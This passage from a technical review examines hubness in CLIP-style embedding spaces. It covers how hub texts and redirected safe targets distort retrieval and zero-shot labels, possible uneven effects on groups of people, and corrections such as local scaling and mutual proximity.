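They also added 1,000 copies of the string, and ran the same tests with a randomly chosen caption for comparison. These are the results for standard CLIP on COCO:

| Added to the gallery | Correct caption first | Correct captions found in the first 1,000 results |
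|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| One random caption | 50.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 copies of a random caption | 50.5% | 98.6% |
| The hub text | 44.2% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 copies of the hub text | 44.1% | 52.2% |

The copies all have the same embedding, like unsafe images collapsed onto a shared target. Together they affect the top result no more than a single copy does, but they fill the places below it. In DFN5B-CLIP, the share of correct captions found in the first 1,000 results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%.

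The random-caption result is as relevant to redirection as the hub-text result. Placing a thousand items at the random caption's position did almost no harm to searches overall, so a collapse does widespread damage only if the position is close to many queries. But the comparison used only one random caption, and a caption from the middle of a popular subject might do more harm. Averages over all queries could also hide damage to the few searches on the caption's own subject.

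### Why search across modalities suffers more

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs as both queries and gallery items. The gallery had 200 bird photographs, one per species, and the queries were 5,724 other bird photographs. In ImageBind, the added image came first in only 5.5% of searches but was in the top ten in 87.7%. In the ViT version of OpenCLIP, it came first 1.9 times as often as the most frequent natural hub, compared with 207 times as often for ImageBind on COCO.

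They suggest that the separation between images and texts explains the difference. In a text-to-image search, all the candidates have low similarity to the query, so a candidate with moderate similarity can rank first. In a search among photographs, the correct answer may show the same species as the query in a similar pose, so a candidate with moderate similarity ranks below it.

Central positions also exist among images. Zhang and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.292 between images in ImageBind, so by the formula above, the centre of the images would have an average cosine of about 0.54 with them, higher than the 0.454 for captions. Image-to-image search is protected because the correct answers are close to the query, but this protection is weaker further down the list, where the competing images are less similar to the query.

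The two experiments also differ in gallery size. Ten results are 5% of a gallery of 200 but only 0.2% of one of 5,000, so it is much easier to reach the top ten in the bird test. However, ordinary hubs show the same contrast between the two kinds of search. The correction that gained 4.5 points for CLIP on COCO gained only 0.4 points in a search among bird photographs and 0.3 among product photographs, although the models also differed.

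### When a safe target would behave like a deliberate hub

Zhang et al. and Deguchi et al. chose positions that were close to as many queries as possible. A safety team chooses a target for its meaning, which limits the damage if the target is the embedding of a real photograph. An unsafe image moved exactly there is as similar to every query as the photograph is, so it can tie for first place only in searches where the photograph already came first. In ImageBind on COCO, the worst choice of photograph would let it tie for first place in 102 of 25,000 searches, or 0.4%. This is an inference from the geometry, and it assumes that training moves the unsafe image exactly to the target and leaves the other embeddings in place.

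To exceed that limit, an image's embedding would have to lie where no ordinary photograph's does. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP train unsafe images to move toward safe captions, which could put them there. The average of many safe captions would be an especially risky target, since it could lie very near the centre of the captions. SafeR-CLIP's images are most worth checking, because its relative loss has no point at which it stops pulling an image toward a caption.

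A target in the middle of a single subject could also affect searches on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and made hubs for individual groups. On average, such a hub came first for every caption in its group (about 25) and for 8.6% of all captions (about 2,150). These hubs are the closest published equivalent to an image that lands at the centre of one safe subject. Hubs made for captions that shared a particular word came first for 28.6% of those captions and only 0.2% of all captions. A standard correction for hubs stopped universal hubs but left both of these kinds largely effective within their own topics.

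How often a hub ranks first depends on the queries as well as the target. Hubs that Zhang and colleagues designed for video captions ranked first for 35.8% of COCO captions, while hubs designed for descriptions of birds ranked first for only 4.8%. A safe target that is central among the captions in a training set may therefore be less central among the queries people type.

These experiments apply most directly when a method retrains the image encoder and the gallery contains unsafe images. If a method retrains only the text encoder, redirected queries can still turn an existing photograph into a hub, but no image moves to a new central position.

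In a test with the unsafe captions of NSFWCaps, the recall figures for redirected models imply that a single redirected image came first in at most about 21% of searches for SafeR-CLIP and 65% for Safe-CLIP. These limits rule out a hub that came first in 85% of searches, as Zhang and colleagues achieved in ImageBind, but not one that came first in 8.6%, as hubs made for a single subject did.

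## When zero-shot predictions pile up on a few classes

A search hub usually pushes the correct result down by one place, where a user can still find it. Zero-shot classification keeps only the top result, so it mislabels an image whenever the nearest class prototype is the wrong one. A prototype that is nearest to images of many kinds becomes a prediction hub. Researchers observed such hubs years before CLIP, in systems that learned to map one embedding space onto another.

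### Labels that became hubs

Those systems had separate spaces for images and words. They used known pairs to learn a linear map from the image space to the word space, then gave a new image the label whose word vector was nearest to the mapped image. The same technique can translate words.

Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, learned a map from 5,000 English–Italian word pairs and used it to translate 1,500 other English words, with 200,000 Italian words as candidates. When they searched with the true Italian vectors, no candidate appeared in more than 11 of the top-twenty lists. With the mapped vectors, the highest count was 40 or 57, depending on the version of the regression. For images mapped to word labels, the highest count rose from 35 to 190. Some hubs made no sense as translations, such as "11/09/2002", which was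 among the twenty nearest neighbours of 110 English words and was the system's translation of "backwardness".

*Hubness and Pollution* (Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni, 2015) counted a label as a hub if it appeared in more than five top-twenty lists. Hubs made up 55.8% of the top labels for mapped images, but only 7.8% when the true word vectors were the queries. Training the map to rank the correct label above wrong ones, instead of minimising squared error, cut the hubs' share for mapped images to 21.6%. Accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 1.9%, so hubs were not the main problem.

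A larger one was what the researchers call pollution. The test images showed nothing from the training set, yet 88% of them received a training label. A label's hubness also correlated more strongly with its closeness to a training label (0.34) than to the overall mean (0.13). Redirection likewise trains a model to map inputs to a fixed set of targets, so unfamiliar inputs may land there too.

Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, explained why the direction of the map matters. The squared distance between a mapped image x and a label y is

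‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x · y

The first term is the same for every label. Regression tends to pull the points it maps toward the origin, which makes the last term smaller, so the label's length has more influence on which label is closest. For example, an image at (0, 1.6) is closer to a label at (0, 2) than to one at (1, 0). If the map shrinks the image to (0, 0.6), the shorter label, (1, 0), is closer. An image at the origin would always get the shortest label.

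Shigeto and colleagues therefore mapped the labels into the image space, so the labels shrank instead. This reduced the skewness of N₁ from 2.61 to 0.08 and raised accuracy from 22.6% to 41.3% on photographs of ten animal classes absent from training. *Learning a Deep Embedding Model for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016) reports that the choice of space also makes a big difference for a neural network.

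CLIP compares only the directions of vectors, so shrinking an image's vector doesn't change its predictions. But redirecting many images to one place in the embedding space would make predictions pile up on a few classes, because they would then depend more on what the images share than on how they differ.

### A bias that every image shares

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions, and several methods are meant to close the gap between them. Sato and colleagues asked why a smaller gap often fails to improve accuracy. They studied a change to CLIP that is simple enough to analyse exactly.

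Their starting point applies to any change in a model. Let s_y be an image's original score for its true class y, and s_c its score for another class c. The margin is Δ = s_y − s_c. If the change adds δ_y to the first score and δ_c to the second, the new margin is Δ + δ_y − δ_c. A correct prediction can therefore flip to c when

δ_c − δ_y > Δ

A correct prediction becomes wrong only if a wrong class's score rises relative to the true class's score by more than the original margin between them. Both scores can rise when this happens, so images and texts can move closer on average while accuracy falls.

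The simple change is called linear correction. Let g be the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. The correction moves every image x to x − αg and every prototype t_c to t_c + αg, where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5 the two means coincide. The new score is

⟨x − αg, t_c + αg⟩ = ⟨x, t_c⟩ + α⟨x, g⟩ − α⟨g, t_c⟩ − α²‖g‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The first term is the original score. Of the three terms that the correction adds, only −α⟨g, t_c⟩ differs between classes. Sato and colleagues define the class bias as

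b_c = −⟨g, t_c⟩

so class c gains αb_c on every image, whatever the image shows. A correct prediction flips when α(b_c − b_y) > Δ. With α = 0.5 and a difference in bias of 0.06, class c gains 0.03 on the true class and takes over every image of y whose margin was smaller than that, unless a third class scores higher still. The formula is an approximation, because the method rescales all vectors to length one after moving them.

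The researchers tested it with CLIP on ten data sets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101, and collections of textures, satellite images, aircraft, flowers, food and pets. At α = 0.5, they computed the rank correlation between b_c and each of three per-class counts.

| Count for class c | Mean correlation | Range across data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled c | 0.743 | 0.570 to 0.891 |
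| Increase over the original model | 0.804 | 0.531 to 0.976 |
| Images that switched from a correct label to c | 0.778 | 0.585 to 0.842 |

All thirty correlations are positive, so the bias predicts fairly well which classes become hubs. The bias depends only on g and the class prototypes, so computing it requires no predictions from the corrected model.

Accuracy fell by 15.1 points on average at this strength. In every data set, accuracy across 21 strengths tended to be lower when the Gini coefficient of the predicted labels was higher (mean rank correlation −0.922). From the most accurate strength to the least accurate, the number of images that changed from a correct to a wrong label rose from 1,556 to 33,804, and the share of these given one of the five most common wrong labels rose from 39.1% to 67.2%.

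Part of the link between concentration and accuracy is arithmetic. If all classes have equally many images and a model predicts one class more often than it occurs, the extra predictions must be wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − R, where R is the Robin Hood index of the predicted labels. Accuracy can also be low without concentration. A model that labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat would have an R of 0 and an accuracy of 0.

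At a fixed correction strength, the data sets whose predictions became more concentrated tended to lose more accuracy, with a mean correlation of −0.86 between the two changes for corrections that narrowed the gap. Fixing the strength matters because a stronger correction could have caused both changes separately.

### Removing the bias

The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Sato and colleagues applied the correction at α = 0.5 and then subtracted αb_c from every class score. Predictions became less concentrated on all ten data sets, and accuracy partly recovered on most of them, so the bias helps cause the hubs. Accuracy did not recover fully on every data set, and other causes or error in the approximation may explain the remaining loss.

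The effect also persists in a larger CLIP model, which lost 10.5 points on average and 22.0 on ImageNet. When Sato and colleagues used five written descriptions of each CIFAR-100 class instead of one short prompt, the Gini coefficient still roughly doubled under strong correction. Averaging several texts does not remove a bias they share. Few-shot classification, where each class has only a few labelled examples, may differ in this respect. Trosten and colleagues note that an example that is a hub attracts images whatever their true class, and that more examples would reduce the effect.

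The causal evidence covers only linear correction. For CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap by training CLIP further, concentration and accuracy were negatively correlated on nine of ten data sets. The correlation was weaker, with a mean of −0.485, and the researchers do not treat it as proof of a cause.

One of their results suggests this caution is justified. The five most common wrong labels took 46.0% of the images that had lost a correct label in CLIPRefine's most accurate version, but 38.8% in its least accurate version. If hubs explained the errors, that share should have been higher in the less accurate version. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP also train the encoders, so the formula for b_c does not necessarily apply to them, but the margin condition does because it holds for any change in the scores.

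### Two class names with one safe target

The following example is an inference from the margin condition and uses invented similarities. ImageNet has classes for revolvers and rifles, and a method that redirects captions about guns could also move these class names. Suppose it moves both to the same safe text, "objects on a table", and leaves the images and all other class names in place.

| Photograph | "Revolver" | "Rifle" | "Power drill" | "Plate" | Safe text |
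|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Rifle | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Power drill | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Plate on a table | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The original model labels all four photographs correctly. After the move, the last column gives the scores for both "revolver" and "rifle". In the revolver photograph, "revolver" originally beat "power drill" by 0.07, but its score falls by 0.09, so the model now labels the photograph "power drill". The rifle photograph gets the same label because "rifle" led by 0.11 and its score falls by 0.12. "Power drill" now gets three of the four predictions, although its prototype never moved.

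By contrast, the model labels the harmless plate as a gun. "Revolver" gains 0.15, more than the margin of 0.14, and "rifle" gains 0.16, more than the margin of 0.15, which leaves the two tied at 0.27. A safety method could thus attach weapon labels to ordinary photographs, and it would mislabel more of them if the safe text resembled more of them.

In a test with 50,000 photographs and 1,000 classes of equal size, each label should appear 50 times. If the safe text outscored all the other classes for 5% of the photographs, "revolver" and "rifle" would share 2,500 predictions. Accuracy on the other classes would fall by about five points at most.

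The class names have to move a long way before predictions pile up. If each name stops halfway, at a cosine of 0.7 with the safe text, the revolver photograph scores 0.28 for "revolver" and 0.23 for "power drill", and all four labels are still correct. Training that keeps short class names near their old positions would therefore prevent the effect.

Average accuracy would hardly reveal a pile-up either. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) describes a method that made CLIP forget seven ImageNet classes, including revolver and rifle. Accuracy on each forgotten class fell to 0.0%, while accuracy on the remaining classes fell by between 0.03% and 2.03%. Those figures do not show which labels the revolver and rifle images received instead.

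### Images pulled toward one prototype

Now suppose that the class names stay put and training moves the images. An image x that travels a fraction a of the way to a target z ends up in the direction of (1 − a)x + az. Let p be the class that z belongs to, L the target's own lead for p over the image's true class, and Δ the image's original margin over p. The image then scores higher for p than for its true class when

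a > Δ / (Δ + L)

If the target is the prototype of p, its cosine is 1 with p and perhaps 0.7 with the true class, so L is 0.3. If the target is a photograph of a plate like the one in the table, L is only 0.14, the photograph's cosine with "plate" minus its cosine with "revolver".

| Original margin of the image | Move needed toward the class text | Move needed toward a photograph |
|---|---|---|
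| 0.02 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 42% |

Small moves of an image embedding are enough to change a zero-shot prediction because CLIP's similarities between images and texts are low, which keeps the margins between classes small. Moving images toward texts is therefore riskier than moving them toward photographs, and Yousaf and colleagues do both in SafeR-CLIP.

If 20 unsafe classes with 50 photographs each all moved to one prototype, that prototype's label would appear 1,050 times instead of 50, and accuracy would fall by two points. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if each unsafe class moved to a different safe class, but no label would appear more than 100 times.

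Neither example can account for much of Safe-CLIP's lost accuracy, because the tests that measured it use mostly harmless images. But some evidence suggests that neighbouring concepts can move along with the targeted ones. Pujol Vidal and colleagues report that MERU, which had often mistaken horses for dogs, became worse at recognising horses after it was made to forget dogs. They suggest that the method treated horses as if they were dogs.

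If training added roughly the same vector w to every image, the score of class c would gain w · t_c on all of them. This is the bias that Sato and colleagues studied, with w in place of −αg. One could then repeat their experiment by measuring the average shift of harmless images, checking whether w · t_c predicts which labels gain, and subtracting w · t_c from the scores to see whether accuracy returns. Nobody appears to have tried this on a redirected model. If the images moved in many different directions, the average shift would be small and subtracting it would achieve little.

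### Telling a hub from general damage

The predicted labels can distinguish a hub from other damage. Imagine a model that labels 10,000 images correctly, 100 in each of 100 classes, and after damage mislabels 1,500 of them. In the first column below, each class loses 15 images, three to each of five similar classes, and gains 15 from other classes. In the second, the model forgets 15 classes completely and assigns all the images in each to the most similar remaining class. In the third, it gives all 1,500 images the same wrong label.

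| | General confusion | Forgotten classes | One hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Highest count for a label | 100 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Robin Hood index | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of new errors with the most common wrong label | 1% | 7% | 100% |
| Classes that lose images to that label | 5 | 1 | 99 |

The Robin Hood index separates general confusion from the other two patterns, but the last two rows are needed to distinguish forgotten classes from a hub. In a confusion matrix with one row per true class and one column per predicted label, a hub fills a single column across the rows of unrelated classes.

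Forgetting alone can send most of a class to one label. *NOVO* (2025), a method that makes image classifiers forget classes, was tested on four broad categories in separate runs. The classifier mostly mistook aquatic mammals for fish, large carnivores for large omnivores and herbivores, and one group of vehicles for the other. It labeled people, who had no close relative among the remaining categories, as "non-insect invertebrates". The four categories went to four different labels, so these errors do not show a common hub. After redirection, the warning sign would be guns, drugs and violence all getting the same unrelated label.

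Uneven class sizes in a test set can also produce predictions that look like hubs. On Caltech101, where some classes have many more images than others, CLIPRefine's accuracy rose with the Gini coefficient of its predicted labels, a measure of how concentrated they are. When Sato and colleagues divided each label's prediction count by the true number of images in its class, the correlation between concentration and accuracy changed from 0.799 to −0.979. They recommend comparing the predicted labels with both the true labels and the original model's predictions.

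Even a genuine prediction hub would not prove that the safe target caused it. In *Mitigating the Hubness Problem for Zero-Shot Learning of 3D Objects*, Cheraghian, Rahman and colleagues (2019) found that predictions pile up more severely for 3D objects than for photographs, and attributed this to the poorer quality of the 3D features. Fine-tuning that damages CLIP's features could therefore create hubs without any redirection. The safe target is the more likely cause if the overused label lies close to it and the hub does not appear in a model fine-tuned on the safe data alone.

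## Whether hubs would fall unevenly on groups of people

Hubs can harm people by appearing in too many searches, for example when one person's photograph comes up in searches about crimes they had nothing to do with. Because every neighbour list has a fixed number of places, hubs can also crowd out other content completely, so people who rely on search cannot find it. Either harm becomes a bias between groups if it affects one group more than another.

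### Songs that nobody hears

Both harms occurred on a music site that used no biased labels. FM4 Soundpark, run by an Austrian public radio station, let artists upload songs and listed the five most similar songs alongside each one as recommendations. Its program compared only the audio, mainly timbre, and did not use popularity. *Mutual proximity graphs for improved reachability in music recommendation* (Flexer and Stevens, 2017) studied 7,665 of the site's songs. The most frequently recommended song appeared in 419 lists, compared with an average of five, and 2,661 songs (35%) appeared in none.

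Browsing made the inequality worse. Flexer and Stevens simulated 100,000 listening sessions of up to 20 songs, each moving at random from one recommendation to the next without repeats. The most visited song came up in about half the sessions (50,186), although no song was in more than 5.5% of the recommendation lists.

A song's hub status had little to do with its quality. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2022) turned 44% of 5,000 songs from the site into hubs by adding barely audible noise (*Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*). When Flexer and Stevens rescaled the distances with mutual proximity, a correction for hubs, the number of songs never recommended fell from 2,661 to 641. The songs and labels were unchanged, so most of the exclusion came from the distance calculation. Flexer, Dorfler and colleagues (2018) therefore treat hubness as a technical form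 of bias (*Hubness as a case of technical algorithmic bias in music recommendation*).

Even so, Flexer, Gasser and Schnitzer (2010) report in *Limitations of interactive music recommendation based on audio content* that the number of different songs downloaded per day doubled after the recommender was introduced, because visitors had previously relied on lists ordered by date or alphabet. They also tried a similarity measure based on changes in loudness. It raised the share of songs that appeared in at least one recommendation list from 65% to 82%, but the share of songs whose nearest neighbour had the same genre fell from 48% to 38%.

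These counts cover the whole catalogue, so they do not show whether some genres or groups of artists lost more than others. The theory of hubs suggests that some would, because music that sounds unlike the rest lies far from the centre, where antihubs are most likely.

### Proverbs in four languages

Research on multilingual search is more relevant to groups of people. If a Bangla proverb retrieves its English translation, the English version should also retrieve the Bangla one. *Hubness, Not Anisotropy, Drives Cross-Lingual Retrieval Asymmetry in Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) tested why this often fails, using 6,518 idioms and proverbs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Arabic and five embedding models, including ones from Google and OpenAI. The study measured reciprocity, which is high when expressions in two languages are often each other's nearest neighbours. The researchers specified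 in advance which results would count against their hypothesis that hubs were the main cause.

Hubness accounted for 49.5% of the variation in reciprocity that the statistical model explained, 1.68 times as much as the next factor. After allowing for the other factors, it explained about 30% of the remaining variation. Anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions, explained only 0.3%.

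Part of this link is arithmetic, because most of a hub's neighbour relations are one-way. The more informative result is that CSLS, a correction that lowers the scores of items close to many others, closed 63.5% of the gap between the worst and the best reciprocity. Its average effect was 130 times that of removing the hub vectors. A likely reason is that other central items replace the removed hubs.

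The experiment is good evidence that hubs make search across languages one-sided, but its overall figures do not show whether Bangla or Arabic speakers lose more than English speakers. In *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues used images to search texts in several languages, and found that models tended to favour texts in widely used languages over texts that matched the image better. Hubs could produce that pattern, but so could better training in those languages.

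### A theory of crowding

A small group can also lose out simply because a larger one has more content nearby. Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, model a query whose correct document lies a certain distance away. The search succeeds if no other document is closer. For documents scattered at random, the probability of success is approximately

P = e^(−λV)

where λ is the density of documents around the query and V is the volume of the space closer to the query than the correct document is. The product λV is the expected number of competitors in that space. With one expected competitor the search succeeds 37% of the time, and with three only 5%.

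Many systems first select a shortlist of L documents and then rank those more carefully. In the model, searches for minority content collapse once the number of majority documents exceeds

N_c = L / I

Here I is the lowest probability, across minority queries, that a majority document lands closer to the query than the correct document does. In the simulation by Ashrafi and Roth, I is about 0.04 and the shortlist holds 20 documents, so the threshold is about 490 majority documents. Success falls steeply around that number.

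They also tested the idea on real embeddings. Using CLIP, they added as many as about 12,000 photographs of 24 similar kinds of mammal to 50 photographs of otters. The share of otter photographs whose nearest neighbour also showed an otter fell from nearly 100% to below 30%. For 50 plots of film noir, the equivalent share fell below 20% after they added about 2,000 plots of crime, action and thriller films. These minorities are topics, and adding thousands of similar items makes almost any search harder, so the application to groups of people remains theoretical.

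The model also covers systems that keep moving documents toward the queries they receive. In a simulation where 98% of the queries were for crime films, the success rate of searches for film noir stayed above 80% for about 1,500 steps, then fell below 10% within another 500. Redirection normally happens once, so this feedback would arise only if the system kept learning from its users afterwards.

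The first part applies more directly, because redirected images add to the density around their target. If they raised the expected number of competitors there from 0.1 to 3, the success rate would fall from 90% to 5%. This drop would affect people whose ordinary photographs were already near the target, even if no filter had ever flagged them.

### From a harm filter to a missing group

Redirection could also harm the people whose content it moves. A filter or a generated data set would first have to link a group's ordinary content with harm, and training would have to redirect that content. Distinct items would then have to merge, or nearly merge, so that searches no longer found them. The evidence is strongest for the first of these steps.

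*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers that detect sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also tended to make more errors on people with lighter skin, so we can't infer from other kinds of bias which group a filter will flag. Some of ShieldCLIP's automatic labels are also wrong, but their overall accuracy does not show whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

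Poppi and colleagues used a language model to write the unsafe captions for Safe-CLIP, so that model's tendencies determine how harm is described in the training data. If the model often added a nationality or religion when it made a caption violent, those words would be more common in the redirected captions than in the safe ones, and the encoder could learn to treat them as signs of harm. Anyone with the data could check this by counting identity terms in the safe and unsafe captions. No such count appears to exist, and the audit by Leu and colleagues cannot replace it because it covers images.

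CLIP may already associate some groups of people with harmful concepts. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images and captions, explains that if many pictures of women come with derogatory text, CLIP learns to associate women with negative sentiment. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) compared prompts that shared a neutral concept, such as an occupation, but differed in gender, age or skin tone. The text embeddings formed two clusters by skin tone. If most of the unsafe captions that mention skin tone fell in one cluster, redirecting them could also move ordinary captions in that cluster.

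It is much less certain that training moves a group's ordinary content. Safe-CLIP's preservation losses protect a group directly only if the safe captions mention it. The nearest evidence of spillover is that MERU became worse at recognising horses after it was made to forget dogs. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines whether making CLIP forget one group of people harms another, using four groups of faces defined by age and gender. It notes that CLIP's demographic concepts reflect social correlations instead of lying on independent axes. An edit aimed at one attribute could therefore affect another. The paper describes the effects of unlearning on fairness as largely underexplored.

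No one appears to have measured whether redirection merges a group's content. Safe-CLIP made safe photographs harder to distinguish from their unsafe counterparts, but that result covers all subjects together. No published study appears to have measured social bias in Safe-CLIP or its successors, or whether redirection makes a group's ordinary photographs harder to find.

The choice of target could add its own bias, because even a generic target such as "a person" is not neutral. According to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), CLIP associates the concept "person" strongly with White people, and the query "a person is cooking" returns unequal numbers of men and women. If redirection moved captions about several ethnic groups to "a person", searches with those captions would probably return mostly White people, even if every result was safe.

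### Exposure before and after a merge

In this invented example, a gallery holds 1,000 ordinary photographs, 100 of which show people from group B. It receives 1,000 searches and returns ten results for each, so each photograph appears ten times on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, all results fit their searches at first.

A filter then wrongly flags 40 of group B's photographs, and training moves all 40 to one point among pictures of empty beaches. That point is the closest one to 20 beach searches, so the flagged photographs fill all 200 places in those lists and no longer appear in any other list. This frees the 400 places they held in their old lists. Suppose half of those places go to other photographs of group B that fit the searches, and the other half go to photographs from the rest of the gallery that don't.

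| Photographs | Number | Appearances before | Appearances after | Appearances after that fit the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, flagged | 40 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| Group B, not flagged | 60 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| All others | 900 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,800 |

Group B appears 1,000 times both before and after the redirection, so a comparison of group totals would show no bias. But nobody can find the 40 flagged photographs by searching for what they show, and people searching for empty beaches get pictures of group B.

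Moving the queries has a different effect. Suppose 50 searches that name group B move to one safe caption, while all the photographs stay in place. Each search used to return ten photographs of group B, and all 50 now return the same ten photographs of other people. Group B's appearances fall from 1,000 to 500. The average for the other 900 photographs rises only from 10 to 10.6, but the entire gain goes to ten of them, which rise from 10 appearances each to 60.

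### Breaking harmful associations

Redirection could also reduce bias, and Poppi and colleagues give biased behaviour as one reason for building Safe-CLIP. If a slur retrieves photographs of the group it insults, moving the slur to a safe caption about something else would stop it from retrieving them. The group would appear less often and be better off, so a fall in a group's exposure is not always a harm.

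The available measurements provide only indirect evidence that Safe-CLIP would reduce the number of searches that present women as sexual objects. In the test with real nude photographs, Safe-CLIP returned safe results more often than CLIP did. This would suggest such a reduction if most of the photographs showed women, but the published figures are not broken down by gender.

The benefit also depends on which encoder is retrained. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found social bias in both text and image embeddings, but most existing methods for removing it work on only one. Retraining only the text encoder could stop a slur from retrieving a group's photographs, but a search that starts from an unsafe image could still return them. Safe-CLIP retrains both encoders, so it could weaken both associations, but it could also move the embeddings of more of the group's ordinary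 photographs.

A model that redirects harmful concepts can both help and harm the same group. A slur for the group may stop retrieving photographs of its members, while the group's ordinary name, which lies close to the slur in the embedding space, moves to the same safe target. Searches for the group's weddings or festivals would then fail. Whether the group benefits overall depends largely on how far its ordinary name moves, and a test that uses only unsafe queries would measure the benefit but not the harm.

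## Local scaling and mutual proximity

Local scaling and mutual proximity, the best-known corrections for hubs, rescale the distances between embeddings without moving the embeddings. A hub is a near neighbour of many points, most of which are not near neighbours of the hub, so both methods treat two points as close only if the distance between them is short compared with each point's distances to other points. They assume a single set of points, such as a photo collection searched with its own photographs, so text-to-image search needs adapted versions.

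### How the distances change

Local scaling began as a clustering technique. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested it as a remedy for hubs. Written as a distance, it is

LS(x, y) = 1 − exp( −d(x, y)² / (σ_x σ_y) )

Here d(x, y) is the original distance, and σ_x is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The scaled distance runs from 0 for identical points to nearly 1 for distant ones. It measures d(x, y) relative to the local σ values, which are small in crowded regions, so the same original distance gives a larger scaled distance there. Hubs usually lie in crowded regions, so they move down other points' nearest-neighbour lists.

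A variant with the unwieldy name "non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure", or NICDM, uses the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, μ, instead of the distance to the k-th:

NICDM(x, y) = d(x, y) / √(μ_x μ_y)

Feldbauer and Flexer expected an average to give more stable results because it should depend less on any one neighbour, but they found that the two versions performed equally well.

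Mutual proximity uses the distances to all points, not only to the nearest ones. It is the probability that a random third point is farther from x than y is, and also farther from y than x is. For n points, one can simply count:

MP(x, y) = (number of points j with d(x, j) > d(x, y) and d(y, j) > d(x, y)) / (n − 2)

A high value means that the points are close, and 1 − MP serves as the new distance. A shortcut treats the two conditions as independent and multiplies their separate probabilities:

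MP_I(x, y) = P(X > d(x, y)) · P(Y > d(x, y))

where X is the distance from x to a random other point and Y the distance from y to one. The Gaussian version goes further and assumes that these distances follow a normal curve. It then needs only the mean and standard deviation of each point's distances.

### A hub loses its place

In the six-point example used earlier to introduce hubs, H appeared in five of the six lists of two neighbours, and E in none. These are the distances from A, H and E:

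| From | H | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.16 | – | 2.24 | 5.39 | 6.08 | 4.47 |
| H | – | 3.16 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 5.10 |
| E | 5.10 | 4.47 | 6.08 | 6.71 | 6.40 | – |

A's nearest neighbours are B and then H. With k = 2, the local scales are 3.16 for A, 2.24 for H and 5.10 for E. The fraction in the exponent is 3.16² / (3.16 × 2.24) = 1.41 for A and H, but only 4.47² / (3.16 × 5.10) = 1.24 for A and E. E therefore replaces H in A's list. E is farther from A than H is, but A is E's nearest neighbour, whereas three other points are closer to H than A is.

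Mutual proximity gives the same result. For A and H, a third point counts only if it is more than 3.16 from both. B is too close to both, and C and D are too close to H, which leaves E, or one point in four. For A and E, both C and D are more than 4.47 from each, or two in four. The shortcuts agree, although the Gaussian version only just does:

| Measure, seen from A | H | E | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
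| Original distance | 3.16 | 4.47 | H |
| Local scaling (lower is closer) | 0.76 | 0.71 | E |
| NICDM (lower is closer) | 1.29 | 1.24 | E |
| Mutual proximity, counted (higher is closer) | 0.25 | 0.50 | E |
| Mutual proximity, independent (higher is closer) | 0.19 | 0.50 | E |
| Mutual proximity, Gaussian (higher is closer) | 0.39 | 0.41 | E |

Over all six lists, local scaling lowers H's count from five to four and raises E's from zero to one. The Robin Hood index falls from 0.25 to 0.17. Skewness, which is erratic in so small a set, rises from 0.84 to 1.00. H is still the biggest hub. In Schnitzer and colleagues' larger test, on 100 sets of random 50-dimensional points, hubs also weakened and antihubs reappeared in some lists, but the two groups never changed places.

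### Time and memory

Starting from a complete table of distances, the time for local scaling and NICDM grows with n². Counted mutual proximity needs n³, because every pair requires a pass through all the third points. The Gaussian shortcut brings this down to n². Feldbauer and Flexer timed the methods on one processor core with 10,000 points. Computing the straight-line distances took 26 seconds, and the corrections added the following:

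| Method | Time grows with | Time for 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| NICDM | n² | 3 seconds |
| Local scaling | n² | 4 seconds |
| Mutual proximity, Gaussian and independent | n² | 8 seconds |
| Mutual proximity, counted | n³ | 23 minutes |

All four produce a new table of n² distances. At eight bytes per distance, that table takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 photographs and 8 terabytes for a million.

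Large galleries therefore need approximations. For mutual proximity, Schnitzer and colleagues estimated each point's mean and standard deviation from its distances to 30 randomly chosen points, so the number of distances needed grows in proportion to n. Flexer and Schnitzer point out in *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?* that local scaling can't use a random sample because it needs the true nearest neighbours. It can use software that finds most of them without comparing every pair. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) offers approximations of both corrections whose time and memory grow linearly with n.

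### What the corrections gained

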